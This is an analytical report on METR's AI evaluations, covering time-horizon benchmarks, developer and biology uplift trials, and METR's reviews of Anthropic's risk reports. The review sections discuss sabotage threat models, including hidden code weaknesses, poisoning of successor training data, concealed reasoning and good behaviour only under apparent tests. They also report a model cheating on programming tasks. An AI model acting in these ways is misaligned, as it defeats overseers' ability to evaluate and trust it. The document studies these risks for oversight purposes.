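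METR did not have to build tasks or time people doing them for this analysis. But the analysis depended on OpenAI publishing the figures, and outsiders can't repeat the measurement because it used OpenAI's private code. A lower loss also doesn't show which tasks a model can do. The analysis may be well worth the staff time for someone forecasting the pace of AI progress, but would be a poor basis for deciding whether to release a particular model.

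### When guardrails get in the way

Benchmarking a publicly available model usually requires little cooperation from its developer, but that can change when the company adds guardrails, which are filters and refusals meant to prevent misuse. In June 2026, critics complained that the guardrails in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made outside scores impossible to interpret.

Suppose a model completes 70 of 100 tasks, fails 10 and has 20 blocked by a guardrail. It scores 70%, but without the guardrail it might have scored anywhere from 70% to 90%. An evaluator who can't tell blocked tasks from failed ones can't work out even that range. Time horizons would be especially vulnerable to this problem because METR's tasks include cybersecurity, where companies have good reason to add guardrails. A new model could then appear less capable than an older one only because its developer had blocked more tasks.

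An evaluator can avoid the problem if the company provides a version without guardrails, but then it needs the company's permission. Outside testing of the Fable series continued. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested a later version on tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand. Hand grading can make it easier to see why a model failed, but it takes much more staff time than automatic scoring.

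A raw score also needs checking because models might cheat or deliberately underperform. METR uses automated monitors to catch both.

### Which decisions it changed

There is much more evidence that people know about the time horizon than that it changed what they did. It can influence decisions most directly through companies' risk assessments. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025 and published the model's time horizon that month. METR also says it tends to prioritize measurements used to assess the risks of autonomous AI.

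OpenAI went ahead with the release, which doesn't show whether a worrying result would have stopped it.

A time horizon is not specific enough for some company decisions. One of Anthropic's capability thresholds asked whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes how researchers were asked this question and said no. A time horizon of several hours would not have settled the question, because a researcher's job involves much more than separate tasks with clear answers.

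The effect on forecasts is easier to document. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (August 2025) used the trend to check an earlier argument for very fast progress. If that argument had been right, models might have reached a horizon of eight hours by then, but GPT-5 had reached only a little over two. He concluded that progress was probably faster than before, but not by much.

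The next year, METR's Ajeya Cotra revised a forecast in the other direction in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Her median guess for the time horizon at the end of 2026 had been 24 hours. She made it when the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. These revisions are changes of belief rather than decisions.

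A different METR project had more influence on one prominent forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast for AI that could replace a company's human researchers to 2027. The biggest of their many reasons was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical pace.

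Investors use the chart, as Alloway said, and it may also have affected politics. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write that it helped prompt calls for an AI slowdown, including from the researcher Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. Both had other reasons for concern, so it is hard to say how much the chart contributed.

Newspaper comparisons of the chart with Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, are even weaker evidence. They show that the chart is famous, so it can reach people who would never read a technical report.

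### What the chart does and doesn't measure

METR's chart shows that the length of certain tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate doubled roughly every seven months. Many readers misunderstand the chart. For example, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI was getting "twice as good" over that period.

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

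METR has tried to correct the most common misreadings, though people who see only the chart won't read the corrections. Thomas Kwa replied to some misreadings in a January 2026 piece listed in METR's *Notes*, and METR's page of measurements answers others. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR's tasks also come from a few technical fields and have clear measures of success, and the people it times are more like new hires than experienced employees who know the project, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do any job for a day.

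The human times are another weakness. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks in version 1.1 lacked valid timings, so METR used expert estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how errors in the human times affect the results. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. The trend is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one model. Even so, changing the tasks for version 1.1 shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, more than any change in those tests.

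The largest gap is between METR's tasks and ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts OpenAI's figure at about 16 minutes, after an adjustment, and Google's at nine minutes.

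Naam's projections convert scores on Epoch's index into time horizons, so they are not METR's own measurements. METR had also found a possible reason for part of the gap. When Kwa and colleagues tested agents on problems in METR's software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. If OpenAI and Google measured tasks by how long they take experienced staff, the difference between contractors' and maintainers' times could explain much of a 33-fold gap, though probably not all of it.

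Automatic scoring may account for some of the rest. METR found in March 2026 that maintainers would reject about half of the code changes by recent agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. An agent can therefore pass the automatic tests and still leave a person with work to do, which is one reason METR also ran trials with programmers working on their own projects.

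## Field experiments on what people achieve with AI

METR's first trial with programmers tested whether AI made them faster at their ordinary work. It ran from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and improve. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and the result, which surprised both METR and the developers.

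### The slowdown of early 2025

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, from a project they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, with AI allowed on 136 and forbidden on 110. When they used AI, they mainly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI tools, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

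Some earlier studies counted lines of code or the number of code changes, which AI can increase without getting more work done, for example by writing longer code. The trial avoided this problem because the developers defined their tasks before randomization.

Tasks took 19% longer on average when developers could use AI. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but by chance the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder. Becker and colleagues corrected for this using the developers' own forecasts:

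log T = α + β × A + δ × log F

Here T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. A β of about 0.17 means that tasks with the same forecast time took 19% longer when developers could use AI.

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off. On average, 34 economists predicted a cut of 39%, and 54 machine learning experts predicted 38%. The developers were fairly good at forecasting which tasks would take longest, so they mostly misjudged the effect of AI.

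Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. The projects were large, with 1.1 million lines of code on average, and depended on knowledge that nobody had written down. The AI tools were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the tools' suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up the output. Developers could always work without AI, so over-optimism probably led them to use it when it didn't help.

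The trial was too small to show much about differences between developers, including whether experience with Cursor helped. The one developer initially known to have more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was about 25% faster with AI. A second developer, who had been slower with AI, later told METR that they had more than 100 hours of experience. With both included, the apparent speed-up fell to roughly zero.

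The 19% figure measures how one set of tools affected 16 developers on projects they knew well. They did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before the release of Claude 4, so the figure is not an estimate of what AI does for programmers now.

### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 to see how the effect was changing. It had around 40 developers by November and eventually 57, including ten from the first trial. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR announced that the results were unreliable and that it would redesign the study.

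The ten returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but METR thought both results probably understated the benefit, because the work that AI helped with most was missing from the data.

Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were keeping some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

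This hides a speed-up. For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to 30 minutes each.

| Tasks the developer submits | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 20 | 14 | 30% |
| All but three of the four that AI speeds up | 14 | 12.5 | 11% |
| Only the six that AI doesn't speed up | 12 | 12 | 0% |

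Random assignment can't correct this because the missing tasks are never randomized. The error grows when people are missing too. Say a second developer refuses to join, and AI would have cut eight of that developer's ten tasks to 30 minutes each, saving 60% of the time. The true saving across both developers is 45%, but if the first developer holds back three tasks, the trial measures 11%.

Developers had also begun to run several AI agents at once, which made it hard to say how long any one task took. Suppose a developer works on one task for an hour while an agent completes another, and records an hour for each. If each task would also have taken an hour without AI, the trial would show no time saved, even though the developer finished both in one hour instead of two.

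METR thought these problems affected a minority of developers and tasks, though the missing developers may be the most enthusiastic users of AI. It concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but that its data were very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. METR's progress report for those months made the stronger claim that the new data suggested "material acceleration". That conclusion relies heavily on conversations with developers and on the argument about missing work, because the measurements alone are compatible with no effect.

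METR had also cut the developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made them less willing to work without AI. If 800 tasks took two hours each, the cut saved about $160,000, less than a third of the top salary METR was advertising in the summer of 2026. METR believes that rising expectations of AI harmed the study more than the lower pay did. Even so, when staff are scarcer than money, saving on participants' pay isn't worth it if it puts months of staff work at risk.

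METR is considering several options, including shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same assigned tasks. It could also have each developer use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect.

### Transcripts, a survey and the problem of changing tasks

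METR also tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts from January 2026, in which seven of its technical staff worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An AI model read a condensed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. A METR researcher divided this estimate by the time the staff member had spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed a message.

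By this measure, AI made the seven people between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on the tasks they used it for. The person with the largest time saving ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. This suggests that a trial in which developers do one task at a time could miss some of the benefit.

METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit because people choose AI for tasks where they expect it to help, and most do other work too. If someone is four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings, their overall gain is 2.5 times. The AI model's estimates were also only within a factor of two or three of people's own, and usually too high. An error that large could make no saving look like a doubling of speed. METR had just 34 human estimates to compare with the model's.

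Epoch AI has adapted the method to use finished code changes instead of full transcripts, and it warns that METR's accuracy check does not apply to the adapted version. Although the method is easy to copy, evaluators need to check its accuracy for each new use.

A deeper problem is that AI changes which tasks people choose. In a small sample of one METR employee's tasks, those they would not have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time. METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if it would take a long time by hand but isn't worth much, so people do it only because AI has made it quick.

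*Task substitution and uplift* (METR, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster AI makes people at the work they did before they had it. Uplift on new tasks is how much faster AI makes them at the work they choose now that they have it. Uplift in value is how much more their work is worth after they have rearranged their time.

Suppose an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four code changes, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a code change. The old work now takes six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. If the engineer still divides the day evenly between documents and code, they write four documents and eight code changes, which would have taken 12 hours without AI. The uplift on the new mix of tasks is therefore 50%.

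The uplift in value is somewhere between the uplift on old tasks and the uplift on new tasks, depending on how well extra code changes can make up for a lack of documents. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, an uplift of 41%. The gaps between the three figures grow as AI gets better at some tasks. If a code change took five hours before AI and one hour with it, the uplift would be 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks.

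Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, set out the mathematics behind this ordering. They model a person who divides a fixed amount of time between tasks to get the most value from it. To do this in practice, people have to know which tasks AI speeds up, and the developers in the first trial were wrong about that. If people misjudge AI badly enough, the ordering may not hold.

Transcripts mostly measure uplift on new tasks, the largest of the three kinds. Judging whether AI is accelerating AI research requires measuring the uplift in value, because a researcher who quickly builds many unnecessary dashboards has not sped up the research.

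METR (2026) asked about value directly in a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported that AI made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question, and made them three times as fast. METR expected such a gap if people were using AI for extra tasks of lower value.

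The people who answered may not be typical, since only about 2% of those METR emailed responded. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who answered tenfold or more to at least two questions about value. It could see public results of the work for two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR suspects this is because they knew about the first trial, though their work may also differ from other people's.

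Respondents thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. The developers in the first trial thought AI had sped them up by a similar amount at about that time, and they were wrong. The survey's respondents were different people doing different work, so they may have been right, but the trial makes their estimate hard to trust. METR used the trial's finding to discount a staff survey that Anthropic had cited in a risk report.

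METR paid about 70% of the survey's participants an average of $200 each, or roughly $49,000 in total. But it didn't have to train them, follow their work for months or persuade them to give up AI.

### A trial aimed at a safety decision

METR saw its developer trials as a possible early warning that AI was speeding up AI research, but no particular decision depended on the result. A trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, had a more direct use, because AI companies have to decide when a model could help amateurs misuse biology so much that it needs stronger safeguards. AI systems had begun to beat experts on written biology tests, but nobody knew how much that ability helped a beginner in a laboratory.

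In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants worked alone on a series of practical tasks for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and the scientists who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

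The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and so few people succeeded that two more in the AI group would have put that group ahead, at 7.8%.

This result is weak evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of people would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because so few succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further on nearly every intermediate step. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but a modest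 one is quite plausible.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) makes the laboratory trial's result look less reassuring. It found that AI helped novices a great deal with biology tasks on a computer, and that they even outperformed experts. The results may differ because laboratory work needs practical skill that text can't easily teach. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

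But the models' mistakes seem to have mattered too. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the AI models had often given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so a repeat with current models could turn out differently if bad advice was an important reason for the result. The analysis also shows that a trial's records can remain useful after its main result is out of date.

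### How much the result changed forecasts

The trial's effect on people's beliefs is unusually well documented. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) before they knew the result. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists overestimated success the most, and superforecasters came closest.

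The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They counted an outbreak as major if it killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

That is a small change in absolute terms, but it could matter to a decision about safeguards. If a safeguard would prevent a tenth of the risk, and a major outbreak counts as a loss of $1 trillion, the safeguard is worth $300 million at a risk of 0.3% and $200 million at 0.2%. The result would change the decision only if the safeguard cost between $200 million and $300 million.

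Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and the forecasters' median estimate of the risk rose to 0.7%. At that level of risk, the same safeguard would be worth $700 million. A repeat is most valuable to a decision-maker who would add safeguards only after a result like that. However, the forecasters did not expect such a result soon, and predicted that only 7% of people with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat.

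### Righetti's five lessons

Luca Righetti, a METR researcher and one of the trial's senior authors, drew five lessons from it in a February post for METR (2026). First, he argues that trials like this can't fit into a company's release schedule. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four leading models came out while the trial was running. He proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether companies' quick tests of each model can be trusted.

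Righetti accepts that this works only if a release is at least partly reversible. A company that controls access to its model can add safeguards after a worrying trial, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. But a company can't add safeguards to copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

His second lesson is that a shortage of skilled people, especially those who can organise a complicated study, is a bigger obstacle than a shortage of money. The trial cost $1.9 million, between his figures of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. But it also needed four people's full attention for more than a year. They had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit the participants before the eight weeks could begin.

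The third lesson is that other important questions will be harder to study. To test whether AI helps teams of experts, evaluators would have to recruit those experts and find a way to measure success at work nobody has done before. Righetti wants evaluators to start practising now.

Fourth, he warns against treating a trial as conclusive, because it measures what participants get from a model, and a determined person with more practice might get more. For example, 40% of participants with AI never uploaded an image, although the models could have used pictures to help find mistakes. Finally, he argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good safeguards take months to develop.

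Righetti helped run the trial and hopes that others will fund more of them, so he has a stake in the method. His account of the staffing problem is still persuasive, because it matches what METR found with hiring. But it also complicates his proposal, since two trials a year would occupy about eight people full-time if each took as much work as the first. He expects later trials to be quicker because the team has more experience, and most of the costs don't depend on how many models participants can use.

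### What the trials cost and who acted on them

METR has not published the staff time for the developer trial, but its paper allows a rough estimate. METR labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand. This was 29% of the developers' working time, so they worked about 490 hours in total. At $150 an hour, their time cost about $74,000. Becker and Rush designed and led the project. If they each spent six months on it, it took about 50 staff-weeks, plus any time their colleagues contributed.

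The biology trial took roughly 200 staff-weeks. At two to four staff-weeks per model, METR could have measured the time horizons of 50 to 100 models with the same work. Those measurements would not have shown whether AI helps a beginner in a laboratory, but a trial has to improve decisions a great deal to justify so much skilled time.

| | Developer trial | Biology trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 16 | 153 |
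| Period of the experiment | February to June 2025 | June to August 2025 |
| Published | July 2025 | February 2026 |
| Cost | About $74,000 in pay for work on tasks | $1.9 million in total |
| Staff time | Perhaps 50 staff-weeks | About 200 staff-weeks |

Evidence that people noticed the trials is much easier to find than evidence that they acted on them. METR lists coverage of the developer trial by Reuters, *The Economist* and others, and an economist repeated its statistical analysis. Yet 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial. They may not have known the result yet, and some found working with AI less tiring even if it was slower.

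Righetti's main evidence that the biology trial had influence is that several people lowered their estimates of the risk. Neither he nor Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* identifies a company or government that changed a decision because of the trial. Companies could hear about the trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that helped fund it and had a representative on its advisory board. That connection is also a reason for some caution about the trial's independence, although the funders had no authority over the design.

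The most obvious argument against trials is that their results arrive late. The biology results appeared six months after the experiment ended, and by then companies had released stronger models. The developer results came out much faster, but the tools improved so quickly that METR was already looking for an updated answer a month later. Trials that require some participants to work without AI are also becoming harder to run. People want these trials because AI is becoming more useful, but that also means it costs more to persuade anyone to work without it.

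Still, the developer trial revealed an error that a survey would have repeated. Participants believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time, when their work had actually taken 19% longer, and asking experts would not have corrected the mistake. The slowdown has not lasted, but the finding about misjudgment still matters because companies and researchers continue to rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

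Subtracting 39 percentage points from every later survey estimate would be a mistake, however, because that figure comes from only 16 developers using the tools of early 2025. METR knows of no other study that has compared a survey and a field experiment using the same people and the same measure. A short trial with well-paid participants who also answered METR's survey questions would show how large the error is now. Evaluators could then use the survey for a year or so, knowing better how far to trust it, and reserve another long trial for a decision that depends on the result.

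## Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. A review of this kind checks whether a company's evidence supports a conclusion the company has already reached, whereas a field experiment produces new evidence. The reviews required no participants or new tasks, so most of them probably took far less staff time than the biology trial, although METR's accounts of its process give dates, not staff hours.

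### How METR reviews a safety case

METR begins by restating Anthropic's argument. Its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act against its developer's intentions in a way that helped cause a later catastrophe. Anthropic had listed nine ways this could happen, such as a model leaving hidden weaknesses in code or poisoning the data used to train its successors. Anthropic argued that each contributed little risk, mainly because Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

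METR then lists the public and private evidence and tests each step from it to the conclusion. For each major claim, it asks whether Anthropic presented its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning is sound and whether METR agrees. METR can agree with a claim but find the argument for it poor. It grades each objection as minor, significant or critical, and only a critical objection is likely to affect the main conclusion.

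Testing the steps matters because safety cases often rely on several safeguards. Suppose a model could cause a disaster only if it got past the company's behaviour tests, monitoring software and human reviewers. If each fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. But if whatever defeats the behaviour tests also defeats the monitoring software, all three fail together 1% of the time. A reviewer can find a mistaken assumption of independence without running any experiments.

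Finally, METR reports on what the company withheld from the public. It considers what kind of information is missing, whether the stated reasons are sound, whether the company fairly balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether the missing passages affect any of METR's disagreements.

Reviewing one of Anthropic's risk reports is a narrower job than assessing the risk from scratch, as METR pointed out when it released the first review. A reviewer who works through the company's argument may overlook a danger that the company never considered.

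### What follows from a bad verdict

Anthropic explained in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that it wrote the report as practice for duties it might later take on under its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It loosened that policy's if-then commitments in February 2026.

The policy's third version gave regular risk reports a larger role, with outside review in some circumstances. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further revisions to the rules, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and changes to redactions and to how the company reviews the reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, can request an outside review but had not done so by then, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

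The looser commitments make a reviewer's verdict less powerful. Under the older policy, showing that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered a promised action. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that if it became less confident that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, its risk reports would need to be more comprehensive, which may be useful but doesn't make a dangerous model safer.

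In the earlier example of a release decision, the stronger test was worth 5.45 if the company always delayed after a warning. If the company delayed in only 10% of cases and otherwise just wrote a longer explanation, the same test would be worth about 0.55, or about a tenth as much.

The older promise was never fully binding, since Anthropic could rewrite it and did. A review can also influence people outside the company, such as legislators and customers. But an evaluator that wants to change Anthropic's own decisions should ask, before starting a review, what the company will do if the review is unfavorable.

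### The two sabotage reviews

METR received a draft of the pilot report from Anthropic on 20 August 2025 and dated its finished review 28 October, almost ten weeks later. A small METR team saw the unredacted report, a critique by Anthropic's own staff and sample data from the company's behaviour tests. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant ability.

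One of METR's follow-up questions led Anthropic to find a mistake. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for expressing bad intentions, the model may keep them but learn not to write them down. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on this written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report.

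METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. It disagreed mainly about whether Opus 4 would need to reason in writing to conceal bad intentions. Anthropic had argued that the model couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but METR thought that simple habits, such as behaving well whenever a situation looked like a test, might need no written reasoning. METR still considered this unlikely to create much risk because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

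An earlier draft of the review contained six significant objections and 17 minor ones. The published version has three significant and nine minor objections, some of them new. Anthropic had dealt with many of the earlier objections by changing its report or supplying more information. At METR's request, it also added a summary of some redacted material, including the fact that it had given METR an estimate of how much more computing went into Opus 4.

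The second review was faster. Anthropic shared its report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, and METR sent back a draft two weeks later. Anthropic revised the report by 3 March, and the next day METR submitted two reviews, one for each version. Three people working full-time throughout would have spent nine staff-weeks on them. METR had the unredacted report and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

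In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR again agreed with the main conclusion, this time that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but was less satisfied with the argument for it. Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, and METR expected Opus 4.6 to recognise many of them as tests. If so, good behaviour in those scenarios would be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

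METR also had its own evidence that Opus 4.6 sometimes misbehaved. While measuring time horizons, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it hadn't looked for cheating in exactly the same way for both models. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. Cheating on a programming task is much less serious than sabotage, but Anthropic's tests had missed some of the model's known misbehaviour, so they might have missed something worse.

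Anthropic's revisions led METR to drop two significant objections and six minor ones. One significant objection was that Anthropic had traced misalignment mainly to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, when earlier stages might also cause it. The other was that the report did not explain clearly enough which abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR was still concerned about models recognising tests.

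METR also recommended changes to Anthropic's practice, which could matter more than changes to the report's text. For example, it suggested that Anthropic monitor nearly all activity in Claude Code, its coding agent, up from 10%. METR admitted that it would have been less confident in its verdict if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks of use were reasonable evidence about the model, but they also meant that the review came too late to inform the release.

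### The survey of 16 employees

METR's third review, from May 2026, was its most critical. It covered the section of Anthropic's February report on whether AI could automate research and development. Automated research could be dangerous in several fields, but Anthropic focused on AI research, which it understood best. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher at the company, so the risk of catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low.

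Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of Anthropic's automatic tests to rule this out, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. At first, three employees said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

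METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the problems with this evidence. The most serious was the wording of the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The results would have been the same whether every employee put the chance at 40% or at zero, and surveying more people wouldn't have fixed this. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

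The follow-up could also have biased the results, because Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied a higher risk. If a fifth of the employees in each group had misread the question, one of the five worrying answers and about two of the 11 reassuring ones would have been mistaken. Anthropic could have corrected the mistaken worrying answer but not the mistaken reassuring ones. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though METR had only summaries of the conversations.

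The survey's framing may have had a similar effect. Employees read in the introduction that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether Anthropic could rule out a higher level of risk, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR also cited its developer trial as a reason to doubt that people could accurately judge AI's effect on their work.

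METR also objected that Anthropic's argument, even if based on a perfect survey, would rule out only the full automation of research. AI could still improve much faster than before if models did all the programming, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction of research.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on the absence of any credible public report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. The verdict therefore depended on work METR had done for other purposes, including its time horizons and the developer trial.

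As in March, METR wrote two versions of its review. It recommends the original, which covers the report as Anthropic first presented it. The updated version accounts for changes METR expected Anthropic to make.

| | Original review | Updated review |
|---|---|---|
| Does the report's evidence support its conclusion? | No | No |
| Does METR agree with the conclusion? | Yes | Yes |
| Survey result | Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no | Anthropic is expected to correct this |
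| Size of the improvements employees were asked to imagine | Report leaves out the word "modest" | Anthropic is expected to add it |
| Survey's answer options and framing | Inadequate | Inadequate |

The employee who didn't answer was one of the five Anthropic had contacted. They never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold, but Anthropic counted them as if they had. An accurate summary would have been that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one didn't answer. METR had criticised the description of the survey in March without reporting this error. It learned about the missing answer from correspondence with Anthropic, so the second look was worthwhile.

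The corrections made the report more accurate but barely strengthened its argument. Anthropic couldn't change the survey's answer options after people had answered, and a new survey would have taken time. METR started the review on 6 March and submitted both versions on 27 April. By then, the question was becoming less important because Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither version covered. METR's advice on designing surveys could still improve later reports.

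### The August report and the figure of 1.97

Anthropic's August report was 186 pages long and covered misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR reviewed the first two subjects separately, with very different access.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called the review relatively lightweight. The section makes eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that Anthropic would probably limit the harm if a model were misaligned. The reviewers made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments, including an improvement to their methods, but did not change their conclusions.

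METR reviewed the section on automated research as part of a much larger eleven-week study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It saw the private version of the report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

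By August, Anthropic was asking how much AI could speed up progress, as well as whether it could replace a researcher. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong post about the report, quotes the policy's threshold as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". The change fits METR's objection in May that AI could be dangerous well before it automated research completely, although Anthropic may have had other reasons for it.

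The threshold compares two rates:

Acceleration = current rate of progress / rate of progress before AI assistance

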